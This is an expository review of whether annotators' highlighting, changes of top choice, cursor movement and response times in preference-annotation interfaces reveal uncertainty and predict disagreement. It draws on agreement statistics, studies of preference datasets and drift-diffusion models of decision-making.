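# Highlighting and Changes of Top Choice as Signals of Annotator Uncertainty, and Whether They Predict Disagreement

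## How do uncertainty, difficulty and disagreement differ?

In preference annotation, an annotator, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt and two or more responses from a language model, then picks the best one or ranks them. Developers use these choices to train and evaluate chatbots. Some interfaces also record details of how the annotator decided, such as which words they highlighted or which response was their top choice before they changed it. Researchers have started to ask whether these records show that an annotator was unsure, and whether they predict that other people will choose differently. Uncertainty is different from disagreement, though, and it is easy to measure one while discussing the other.

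*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used collections whose annotation tasks differ. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 response pairs, four annotators per pair say which response they prefer or call it a tie, and mark the preferred one as significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores is used as the preference.

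In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a second model on these choices. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r, for how good the response is. The usual training recipe, called Bradley-Terry, turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made, and the developer then tunes the language model towards responses with high rewards. When several people have judged the same pair, standard practice is to take the majority vote before training. Training then treats a pair on which four annotators split three to one the same as a pair on which all four agreed.

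### Three things that people run together

Item difficulty is how hard an item is for annotators in general to judge. Annotator uncertainty is how unsure one annotator is about one judgement, so two annotators can judge the same pair and only one of them may be unsure. Disagreement means that annotators gave the same item different labels. Researchers can count only disagreement directly from an ordinary dataset, which is probably why they so often use it to estimate the other two.

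*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes projects that use low agreement as a measure of how hard an item is and then set the hard items aside. This assumes that each item has one true label, which disagreement hides. The assumption is reasonable for counting how often a name occurs in a document, but much less so for deciding whether a remark is sexist, where annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Preference annotation mixes both kinds of judgement, often within a single pair. For example, one response may contain a wrong date but have the nicer tone.

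In *PADMÉ*, a study of how people and models judge transcripts of AI agents, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) averaged three annotators' ratings of their own confidence and used the average as a proxy for difficulty. An item that very confident annotators disagree on would count as easy by this measure, although it would count as hard in the projects that Kraus and Kroll describe.

In *Subjective Logic Encodings*, Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025) distinguish an annotator's confidence from disagreement. They add reliability as a third factor, because a highly confident annotator may still give wrong or inconsistent labels. They point out that existing methods for learning from annotators' differing opinions use only disagreement. They knew of no real dataset that recorded all three, so they illustrated their approach on synthetic labels.

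Four invented pairs show how doubt and disagreement can combine. Ana and Ben judge all of them.

- Sure and agreeing: the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. One response is Canberra, the other Sydney. Both annotators pick Canberra at once.
- Sure and disagreeing: a user asks how often to water a cactus. One response is two sentences long, the other a full page with headings. Ana wants the short one and Ben the thorough one. Neither hesitates, and each would choose the same way next week. This is taste.
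- Unsure and disagreeing: two summaries of a long contract each leave out a clause. Neither annotator can tell which omission matters more. Each more or less tosses a coin, and the coins land differently.
- Unsure and agreeing: two responses explain whether a pair of medicines is safe to take together. Neither annotator knows any pharmacology. Both go for the response that sounds more technical, so they share a guess, or a bias.

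Even a perfect detector of doubt would miss the cactus pair and flag the medicines pair. Chance weakens the link between doubt and disagreement further. Two people who guess at random between two responses agree half the time, so if doubt always meant a pure guess, annotators would still agree on about half of the items where both were unsure. We should therefore not expect even a very good signal of uncertainty to predict disagreement very closely.

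### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that some agreement comes free. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, sets out the standard corrections. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the agreement observed and P_e the agreement to expect if each annotator kept their own overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

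Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 pairs and agree on 80, so P_o is 0.80. If each chooses response A half the time, by chance they will both choose A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both choose B in another 0.25. P_e is therefore 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. If each instead chooses A 90% of the time and they still agree on 80 pairs, P_e rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.02 / 0.18, or about −0.11.

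The counts explain the drop. If Ana and Ben each chose A 90 times and agreed 80 times, all 80 agreements were on A. Each also chose B ten times, but never for the same pair, so they disagreed on every case that needed some discrimination. James notes the general problem, under the name "kappa paradox", that kappa can be low while raw agreement is high when labels are lopsided.

How much this matters for preference data depends on what "A" stands for. If A is always the output of one model, and that model usually wins, most labels are "A" and kappa drops sharply. If the interface shuffles which output appears on the left and the label is "left" or "right", each annotator will choose "left" about half the time, and the same judgements give a kappa near 0.6. Anyone comparing kappas across preference studies should first check what the labels stand for.

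Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if labels were drawn at random from one common pool. Alpha works for any number of annotators, handles missing labels, and can treat "much better" against "slightly better" as a smaller disagreement than "A" against "B". For two annotators with complete, unordered labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because alpha pools both people's labels and adjusts for sample size. James describes the two as equivalent in this case. For Ana and Ben, alpha is 0.602 and −0.106. Kraus and Kroll recommend alpha when not every annotator sees every item, as is normal in crowdsourced work.

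Both coefficients are computed only from labels, so two confident people with opposite tastes can produce the same number as two people who are guessing.

### What people disagree about

The best evidence on how much disagreement in preference data comes from doubt is from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Earlier releases had given only combined labels. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed on which response was better, and left out pairs on which everyone had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement was low overall. A version of kappa that counts near misses as milder disagreements was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

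To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and created ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs per dataset to test whether they could apply the categories consistently, and reached alphas of 0.68 and 0.62.

| Cause of diverging preference | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
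| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. With samples this small, any single figure could easily be off by ten points, but the order of the top causes is still clear. People disagree most about length, then about layout and how to interpret the prompt. Errors, where one would most expect annotators to struggle, are a cause in at most a quarter of the sample.

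Much disagreement therefore resembles the cactus pair and does not reflect doubt. The strongest evidence is a subset of pairs in which each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better. These pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, or more than a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and well over half of those in HelpSteer2.

The researchers identified the causes of disagreement by reading the texts themselves, so the causes are good evidence of how the responses differed but only indirect evidence of what the annotators were thinking. The selection also favours disagreements of taste over doubt, because it excluded pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference, where one would expect to find annotators who could not decide. Doubt must therefore account for a somewhat larger share of all disagreements than the table suggests, though nobody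 can tell by how much from these data.

The mixture is a practical problem for reward models. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two rewards could identify the pairs on which people strongly disagreed. It could not for Bradley-Terry models trained on majority votes, which scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on all the individual labels, which learned both an average and a spread for each reward, did better, scoring 0.615 and 0.582.

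### Asking annotators how sure they are

The direct way to measure uncertainty is to ask annotators how sure they are, and agreement tends to be higher when they say they are certain. In Chang and colleagues' study, six annotators in two panels of three compared 150 pairs of transcripts and marked each choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three members of a panel were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of unsupported claims in model outputs, reports a similar gap, with agreement of 0.68 for claims where no annotator reported uncertainty and 0.38 where at least one did. It also cites corresponding figures of 0.55 and 0.21 for AmbiFC, an earlier dataset of the same general kind.

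Two annotators can both be certain and still disagree. Across all pairings of annotators in Chang and colleagues' panels, two people were both certain about the same pair 176 times, and in 39 of those cases they had chosen opposite sides. They therefore agreed 78% of the time, compared with 61% when at least one of them was less than certain. Random choices would give 50%. The panels were small, and all six annotators worked at the same company as Chang and colleagues. Still, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found a similar pattern when people judged whether a statement follows from a text. Five people labelled each item and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was lower on items that split three to two (4.67) than on unanimous items (5.39), but it was still well above the scale's midpoint of 3.5.

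A stricter test of doubt is to ask the same person the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same response pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" choices were inconsistent enough that the researchers dropped them from their model tests. Preference strength, which some researchers infer from response times, is how much better a response seems, not how sure the annotator is. In practice, though, weak preferences appear to be less consistent. Repeating every judgement also doubles the cost of annotation, so it is hardly practical for a whole dataset.

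*Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) asked annotators for a range instead of a single rating. They rated how toxic online comments were, or how filling a meal in a photograph looked, on a sliding scale marked with items that already had ratings. Each annotator moved a lower handle up until they could no longer say with confidence that the neighbouring example ranked below the new item, then moved an upper handle down in the same way. The width of the range measures that person's own uncertainty about the item.

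Range width was almost unrelated to disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that it explained less than 1% of the variation in the spread of other workers' single ratings, in both domains. People disagreed more about meals that looked less filling but did not set wider ranges for them, so each person was apparently sure of their own view. The link between range width and disagreement is much weaker than the one found with confidence ratings. Part of the difference may be that a range measures how finely someone can place an item among its neighbours, which is not quite the same as doubt about a choice between two answers. Both measures also came from few people per item, which adds noise that would weaken any correlation.

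Ranges take longer to collect than single ratings. Rating ten meals with ranges took a median of 429.5 seconds, including training, compared with 307.5 seconds for single ratings. For ten comments, the medians were 592.5 and 238 seconds. A one-click confidence rating is quicker, but it is another rating scale, and people may mean different things by "certain".

Asking people how confident they are can also change their answers. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, showed students two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which held more. In some blocks the students chose between "left" and "right". In others they decided and rated their confidence in one click, using four buttons from "definitely left" to "definitely right". With four buttons, accuracy fell from 78% to 75% in the first experiment and from 79.2% to 71.3% in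 the second, and responses were slower. Accuracy did not fall when the confidence question came after the decision. Earlier studies of such follow-up questions variously found small gains, small losses and no effect. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* traced the influence of ratings on a reasoning test to the word "confident" itself, which appeared on the screen after each item.

Glimpsing dots is very different from reading two essays, so those percentages should not be applied to preference annotation. However, the four-button format is worryingly similar to a preference scale with the options "A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B much better". A confidence question is probably safest on a separate screen after the choice, but it still takes time on every item and depends on people knowing and reporting their own doubt. Recording clicks adds no question to the task,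 which is the main reason to look at behaviour.

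## What does an annotation interface record, and how does a log become a signal?

Most annotation happens in a web browser, which already detects clicks, key presses and cursor movements so that pages can respond to them. A short script can save each one with the time it happened, producing an interaction log. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a background script to log 32 professional annotators as they made 4,200 preference judgements.

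### What the browser can record

Apache Flagon's *UserALE.js' Data Schema*, the documentation for the open-source logging script UserALE.js, includes a complete log entry for one click. The entry contains the button's name, size and position, the cursor's coordinates (66 pixels across and 220 down), the time in milliseconds, the screen size, and codes for the user and session. Other events need other details. The table draws mainly on logs from He and colleagues and from *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, in which Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) recorded crowd workers judging search results.

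| Event | What the entry contains, besides the time |
|---|---|
| Click | Coordinates, part of the page, text under the cursor |
| Text selection | The selected words and where they are |
| Highlight | The word, and whether the click marked or unmarked it |
| Choice | The response or rating chosen |
| Scroll | Direction and distance |
| Cursor movement | Coordinates before and after, or distance moved |
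| Key press, copy or paste | The key or the action |
| Loss of window focus | How long the annotator was away from the task's window |

Recording highlights and choices takes some planning. A general-purpose script records that someone clicked a certain button, but not that the click replaced summary B with summary D as the top choice. The interface has to save that change, or enough information to work it out later.

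Several free tools can record how annotators use an interface. *MmmTurkey* (Dang, Hutson and Lease, 2016) describes a framework for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The framework has separate recorders, called auditors, for activity such as clicks, mouse movements and changes of browser tab, and the researcher chooses which to switch on. One auditor stores only the total number of clicks, which is enough to identify someone who barely touched the page but not to count re-selections. Goyal and colleagues collected their data with this framework. A lighter version, *turkey-lite*, needs one added line in the task's page and saves its log in the same file as the answers.

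Other tools, such as mousetrap-web, a browser library for mouse-tracking studies, specialise in cursor paths. *Detecting Respondent Burden in Online Surveys* (Leipold, Kieslich and colleagues, 2024) used it to save the cursor's position about every 16 milliseconds while it moved. UserALE.js keeps its logs smaller by merging frequent events. One example entry stands for 14 mouse-over events in 480 milliseconds. Merged entries can be used to measure how long the cursor stayed somewhere, but they don't preserve the path it took.

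To interpret cursor coordinates, a researcher also needs to know what was at that spot on the annotator's screen. The mouse-tracking extension for jsPsych, a popular framework for browser experiments, can therefore save the outline of each element on the page along with the cursor's position.

### Uncovering text with the cursor

On an ordinary page, people can leave the cursor in a margin while they read. Mouse tracking for reading prevents this by blurring all the text except a small area around the cursor. The annotator has to move the cursor to a word to read it, so the log approximates where they were looking.

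Ethan Wilcox and colleagues introduced the technique in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024). Their word-by-word reading times correlated well with existing eye-tracking data for the same English texts, and better than times from self-paced reading, an older method in which the reader presses a key to see each new word. Readers sometimes stopped the mouse on individual words, much as eyes do, and sometimes moved it steadily along the line, slowing down at difficult places.

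De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, applied the technique to preference annotation for their PreferRead dataset, blurring a prompt and two responses. They recorded when the cursor entered and left each character, then added up the times for the characters in each word. In a pilot survey with 68 replies, 20 people mentioned the mouse tracking, and seven of them complained, mostly that it slowed their reading. The method also changes the behaviour it measures, since people don't normally read through a small moving window.

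### From events to signals

Raw logs are hard to use directly. He et al. asked language models to predict which response a particular annotator would choose, or whether they would stay neutral, from examples of that person's earlier judgements. Adding the event logs to the examples lowered average accuracy from 48.9% to 45.7% for judgements of which response was less harmful, and from 50.1% to 49.2% for judgements of which was more helpful. They suggest that summaries, such as how often someone re-read a text, might work better than lists of events, but they did not test this.

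A behavioural signal is a summary of an interface log. In the invented log below, Ana must choose the best of four summaries, A to D, of an article about a town. The article has 130 words and each summary has 20. The summaries are stacked in a column next to the article. Each text is readable only while the cursor is on it, and a Submit button appears beside the selected summary.

| Time (s) | Event | Cursor height (pixels from top) | Then still for (s) |
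|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Page opens with the cursor on the article | 150 | 30.4 |
| 31.0 | Cursor enters A | 150 | 5.2 |
| 37.0 | Cursor enters B | 250 | 4.4 |
| 42.0 | Ana highlights "flood" in B | 250 | 1.2 |
| 44.0 | Ana selects B | 250 | 0.3 |
| 45.0 | Cursor enters C | 350 | 4.5 |
| 50.0 | Cursor enters D | 450 | 5.1 |
| 56.0 | Ana selects D, which replaces B | 450 | 0.4 |
| 57.0 | Cursor enters C | 350 | 0.0 |
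| 57.3 | Cursor enters B | 250 | 3.0 |
| 61.0 | Ana selects B, which replaces D | 250 | 1.1 |
| 63.0 | Ana submits B | 250 | – |

The next table defines each signal and gives its value for Ana. The values exclude visits to a text that last less than a second, as de Langis and colleagues do, and the time before the first movement, as Leipold and colleagues do.

| Signal | Definition | Ana |
|---|---|---|
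| Highlighted words | Number of different words the annotator marked | 1 |
| Re-selections | Number of times the top choice changed before submission | 2 |
| Deselections | Number of times a selected response lost its place | 2 |
| Net change | Whether the submitted response differs from the first one selected | No |
| Re-reading | Whether the annotator left a text and later returned to it | Yes (B) |
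| Path length | Number of moves from one text to another | 5 |
| Loop | Whether the annotator went from one response to another and straight back | No |
| Pauses | Number of periods over 500 ms without cursor movement | 7 |
| Reversals | Number of changes in the cursor's vertical direction | 1 |
| Time per word | Time on the item divided by the words in it | 300 ms |

Ana chose B, then D, then B again. Her first selection does not count as a re-selection because it replaced nothing. For any sequence of choices c₁, c₂, …, cₖ, the number of re-selections is the number of choices that differ from the one before, and there is a net change when cₖ differs from c₁. Ana therefore has two re-selections and no net change. If she had selected B, then D, and submitted D, she would have had one re-selection and a net change. The dataset would contain only her final choice, B in the first case and D in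 the second. With only two possible responses, an even number of re-selections always leads back to the first choice, so an annotator can change their mind four times and still have no net change.

Counts also lose information about which options the annotator chose and when. The sequences B, D, B and B, D, C both contain two re-selections, but only the first sequence returns to an earlier top choice. Goyal and colleagues point out that a click, a scroll and another click within five seconds look the same as those three events spread over half a minute, unless the researcher also measures the time between them.

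### Choices that change the numbers

Most of the values in the table depend on decisions that someone else could reasonably make differently, such as the one-second minimum for a visit. Ana's cursor crossed C in 0.3 seconds on her way from D back to B. Without the minimum, that crossing would count as re-reading C, path length would rise from 5 to 6, and C, D, C would count as a loop. De Langis and colleagues adopted their rule for this reason, after seeing cursors briefly cross a response before the annotator had read the prompt. The rule can also discard real reading, such as a half-second glance back to check a date.

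De Langis and colleagues say in one place that a loop requires the annotator to go back and forth between the two responses at least once, and in another at least twice, so anyone repeating their analysis should check the released code. Their definition also assumes there are only two responses. Ana had four. She weighed B against D, but her path contains no direct loop because she read C in between.

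Filtering a log by the time spent on each word can remove signs of hesitation. The PreferRead analysis drops stops of less than 160 milliseconds on a word, as too quick for reading, and stops of more than 4,000 milliseconds, as probable distraction. If someone doubts a claim and stops on one of its words for five seconds, the analysis drops the entire stop.

The same applies to pauses. Leipold and colleagues count a pause after half a second, while earlier survey research by Horwitz and colleagues required two seconds, which would reduce Ana's seven pauses to five. The mousetrap package for the statistics program R, which many researchers use to compute these measures, includes the initial still period by default, which would give Ana eight. By default it also counts changes of direction for even the smallest movement, so a slight hand tremor can add several. The package calls these changes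 "flips" and uses "reversals" for the number of times the cursor crosses an axis of the coordinate system.

Time measurements have to account for long breaks, because a single phone call can outweigh every other difference in time. Goyal et al. measured the share of time that the task's window was active, while He et al. removed idle periods longer than 30 seconds. The 30-second rule would delete the 30.4 seconds in Ana's log when she read the article without moving the mouse, reducing her time per word from 300 to 155 milliseconds. This was probably less of a problem in the study by He et al., where the interface revealed the material in stages and annotators had to keep acting.

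Accidental clicks can create false signals. If someone quickly clicks a word three times, the interface marks it, unmarks it and marks it again, producing three clicks but only one highlighted word. UserALE.js can flag three or more clicks on the same target within a second, which makes these bursts easy to find. For choices, a researcher could count only selections that last at least a second. Ana kept D for five seconds, so both of her re-selections would count, but a slip she corrected within a second would not.

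Highlighting also raises the question of what to count. In the interface tested in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), clicking a word marks every occurrence of it in the article and the summaries. If "flood" appears five times across Ana's texts, one click marks five words. Counting all five would mostly measure how often the texts repeat the word.

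#### Text length

Longer texts take longer to read and produce more cursor movement. Leipold and colleagues tested this by adding sentences with no useful information to quiz questions. For the easiest questions, the average time rose from 7.3 to 11.5 seconds, pauses from 1.33 to 2.19, and vertical reversals from 2.93 to 3.91. A researcher who ignored length could mistake long items for difficult ones.

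Dividing by the number of words is the usual remedy, but studies differ in which words and which time they count. Gooding and colleagues divided by the length of the source text and summaries together, which gives Ana's 300 milliseconds per word. De Langis and colleagues used only the responses, which for Ana gives 32 seconds over 80 words, or 400 milliseconds per word. In *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing*, Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2025) used mouse tracking to study how people read partly hidden words, and counted only the time spent on a word during the first pass. That suits their question, but it would be a poor choice for studying doubt because, applied to a whole summary, it would count the 8 seconds of Ana's first visit to B but not the 5.7 seconds of her second, when she was changing her mind.

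Dividing time by word count can also overcorrect for length. Suppose every item takes 10 seconds for settling in and clicking, plus a quarter of a second per word. A 50-word item then takes 22.5 seconds, or 450 milliseconds per word, and a 500-word item takes 135 seconds, or 270 milliseconds per word. The short item looks much slower although the reading speed is identical. Including length as a separate variable in a regression avoids this.

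#### The number of options and the type of task

More options mean more changes, even from an annotator who has no doubts. Imagine someone who reads responses in random order and always selects the best so far. The second response beats the first half the time, the third is the best of three a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of re-selections for n responses is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

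which is 0.5 for two responses and about 1.28 for five. Another annotator, equally sure, might read everything first and click once. Part of any difference in re-selections between people is therefore just a difference in when they start clicking. Path length has a similar floor: visiting a source text and then each response once takes two moves with two responses and four with four, so Ana's path of five is only one above the minimum.

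Ranking produces more changes than picking a single favourite. Gooding and colleagues' older interface asked for the best of five summaries, while the new one asked for a ranked list of the top few, with annotators deciding how many. An annotator may put B first and later place D above it only because they have now reached D. If an interface numbers summaries in the order they are clicked, adding a new favourite may mean clearing the list and starting again, so one change of mind produces several deselections. Removing the third-placed summary is also a deselection, but it doesn't change the top choice. This difference matters for interpreting the pilot study because Gooding and colleagues first describe their measure as how often annotators changed their top choice, and later as how often they deselected an option.

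### Doubt that leaves no clicks

Suppose Ben judges the same summaries on an ordinary page where all the text is visible. He reads everything, wavers between B and D for 20 seconds without moving the mouse, then selects B and submits. His log contains no highlights, re-selections or loops, so he looks more decided than Ana, who may have been trying out her choices as she read. His doubt would show up only as a long pause and a slow response, either of which could equally mean that he stopped to answer a message. Blurring the text would help reveal his doubt if he went back to re-read, but not if he compared the two summaries from memory.

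He and colleagues tried to recover this missing part by replaying each session to the annotator and asking them to explain what they had been thinking. The explanations helped the language models predict that person's other choices, but the raw logs had not. However, explaining took about five minutes per item, compared with less than one for the judgement itself, and people explaining a choice afterwards may make their reasoning sound more orderly than it was.

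## Why would doubt show in behaviour, and does it when difficulty is controlled?

In psychology, the drift-diffusion model is a well-tested explanation of why people take longer over choices they find hard. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews the model for quick choices between two options.

The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence. Suppose Ana is choosing between summaries B and D. Anything she notices in B's favour raises the total, and anything in D's favour lowers it. She picks B if the total reaches +a and D if it reaches −a. The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves. It is large when one summary seems clearly better to her and close to zero when the two seem about equal. Random noise also moves the total, because she notices things in no fixed order and misjudges some of them.

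If the noise has a standard size (a variance of 1 per unit of time), the probability P that Ana picks B and the average time T she takes are

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

T = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. When the drift is exactly 0, T is a². *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives both formulas. The time formula goes back to Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), who studied how people judge weak and strong visual signals in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*.

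With barriers at +1 and −1, the formulas give these values. Time is in the model's own units, not seconds.

| Drift v | Chance of picking B | Average time | Chance that two like-minded annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

At a drift of 0.2, the total moves mostly at random. Ana takes about twice as long as at a drift of 2, and picks the summary she favours on balance only 60% of the time. The last column assumes that Ben has the same drift and barriers as Ana but his own random noise. The probability that they agree, by both picking B or both picking D, is P² + (1 − P)². Slow choices and disagreement occur together here because a weak drift causes both.

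If the drift is the gap between two rewards and a is one half, the formula for P becomes the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on this equivalence. Response times also carry information about preference strength that the choice alone does not, which is why *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) adds them to the data from which a model learns people's preferences.

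### Two annotators who want different things

In the cactus pair, Ana wants the short answer and Ben wants the thorough one, so Ana's drift is +2 and Ben's is −2. Each takes 0.48 units on average to decide, as fast as in the last row of the table. They agree only if exactly one of them picks the answer they don't want, which happens 2 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 3.5%, of the time.

The model therefore predicts that hesitation will track disagreement that comes from doubt but not disagreement that comes from taste, so how well it predicts disagreement overall depends on the mix of items. Imagine 100 pairs, 20 of which are near toss-ups that annotators decide slowly, with a drift of 0.2 for both annotators. The other 80 are decided fast. If they are 60 clear wins, where both drifts are +2, and 20 clashes of taste, annotators will agree on about 73% of the fast pairs and 52% of the slow ones,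 so slowness is a useful warning. If they are instead 40 clear wins and 40 clashes of taste, annotators will agree on 50% of the fast pairs and 52% of the slow ones. Hesitation then no longer helps predict disagreement, although it reflects doubt just as well as before.

Two studies could thus record the same signal equally carefully and reach different conclusions because one used questions of fact and the other questions of style. The link would probably be stronger for questions of fact.

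### What else affects the time

Response times vary a lot between judgements even when the drift is fixed. The variance formula in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* gives a standard deviation of 0.80 at a drift of 0.2 (a near toss-up) and 0.32 at a drift of 2 (a clear-cut choice). By my calculation from the same model, about three in ten near toss-ups would finish sooner than the average clear-cut choice. One slow response is therefore weak evidence of doubt, and an average over many responses is much better evidence.

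People also differ in how much evidence they want before they choose, which the model represents by the distance to the barriers. Ratcliff and McKoon describe experiments that separate this from difficulty. Harder stimuli worsened the evidence, while instructions to be quick or accurate changed how much of it people required. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a drift of 1, but Ana's barriers are at 2 and Ben's at 0.5. Ana takes 1.93 units of time on average and picks the option she favours 98% of the time. Ben takes 0.23 units and picks the option he favours 73% of the time. Someone who compared their times would conclude that Ana was less sure, although her choices are far more consistent.

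Finally, recorded response time includes more than the time spent deciding. *Preference Learning with Response Time* adds a separate non-decision time for taking in the options. In experiments with simple pictures, this lasts a fraction of a second, but at 250 words a minute, reading two 300-word responses takes almost two and a half minutes. If one unit of the model's time were ten seconds, a near toss-up and a clear choice would differ by only five seconds, which ordinary variation in reading speed could easily hide. Subtracting the reading time would not fully solve this problem, because annotators start to form a view while still reading.

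Researchers have applied the model to more than simple pictures. *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, for example, applies it to survey questions that people answer about themselves. Preference annotation fits the model less well, because a judgement may take a minute and involve several criteria, and the annotator chooses what to read next. The formulas are best used to predict which patterns to expect, not to measure anyone's doubt in seconds.

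The basic model also covers only choices and response times. To predict re-reading and extra cursor movement, we have to assume that people go back to the texts for more evidence while their running total is still short of the decision threshold. That assumption is plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

### Changing a provisional choice

In the basic model nobody re-selects, because the decision ends as soon as the total reaches a barrier. *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) extended the model to explain reversals. Three people watched a cloud of moving dots and pushed a handle left or right to show the dots' overall direction. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, but in some trials the hand set off towards one target and then curved to the other. Most of these changes corrected an error.

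The explanation is that seeing the dots and starting a movement took 300 to 400 milliseconds, so the last dots on the screen came too late to influence the first choice. Resulaj and colleagues tested this with the random fluctuations in the dots' motion. Early fluctuations tended to favour the first choice, but in trials with a change of mind, those just before the hand moved tended to favour the final choice. In the extended model, the total therefore keeps changing after the first choice, and the person switches if the total reaches a new barrier on the other side before a deadline.

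Re-selection fits this account if a click on a top choice is a provisional decision. Ana selects B, reads on, finds something better in D and switches. But her late evidence is text she had not yet read or compared, whereas in this account it is an image the brain is still processing. Resulaj and colleagues note that their mechanism cannot explain every change of mind and would need elaboration to cover changes that depend on memory or on a new way of weighing the options. Both kinds of change are probably common in annotation, for instance when someone decides halfway through that accuracy matters more than tone.

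#### Haste or doubt

Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, tried to remove late evidence. Eleven people watched moving dots for 800 milliseconds and were told to wait until the dots had gone before moving a mouse to one of two targets. They still changed course in 3% of trials. Most of these changes came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots had disappeared, which is too late for the delay to explain. Changes were more likely when the motion was weak and when the person had been slow to start moving.

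Earlier experiments had linked changes of mind to fast first choices instead. When Resulaj and colleagues asked two of their participants to take more time, their first choices became more accurate and they changed their minds less often. An annotator can therefore re-select because of haste as well as doubt.

Difficulty also affects changes of mind less simply than it affects time. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, a study of four participants, reports the most changes at low motion strengths, where first choices were more often wrong. But Resulaj and colleagues found that people were most likely to correct an error at intermediate strengths, since reversing a choice takes fairly strong evidence in the other direction. By the same reasoning, an annotator could hesitate for a long time between two nearly equivalent responses without ever finding a reason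 to switch.

How often people change their minds depends heavily on the task. In *An initial ‘snapshot’ of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, which used brightness instead of motion, participants changed their response in 24% of trials, eight times the rate that Atiya and colleagues found. Resulaj and colleagues suspect that people avoid changes that require effort and take longer over the first decision instead. If so, equally unsure annotators will re-select less often when an interface requires several clicks to replace a top choice. People also change their minds when they have more than two options. The 14 participants in *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* did so with four possible answers, sometimes switching to a target diagonally across the screen.

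#### Does a change leave people unsure?

Disagreement depends on the final choice, and the doubt behind a re-selection may have gone by then. In the brightness experiment, for example, participants' first responses were right in 66.95% of trials. They then corrected a wrong response in 18.53% of trials and changed a correct response to a wrong one in 5.38%, which brought final accuracy to 80.10%. By these figures, final responses were right in about 78% of the trials with a change and 81% of those without, so knowing that someone had changed their mind would have been almost no help in finding the wrong answers.

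By contrast, Atiya and colleagues found that final accuracy was clearly lower in trials with a change than in those without one. One plausible reason is that their participants had nothing further to look at, so a change more often reflected continuing doubt than better information. A simple count of re-selections does not distinguish between these two kinds of change. An annotator who re-selects after finding a factual error resembles the participants in the brightness experiment, while one who goes back and forth between two summaries after reading everything is closer to those of Atiya and colleagues.

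Doubt can also change while the choice stays the same. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, by van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, four participants moved a handle to one of four targets, each representing left or right with high or low confidence. They changed course in 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, depending on the person, and revised their confidence more often than their answer. A single process of accumulating evidence accounted for their choices, response times, confidence and later revisions. This supports a link between re-selection and uncertainty, but a log of top choices would contain only the revisions that changed the answer.

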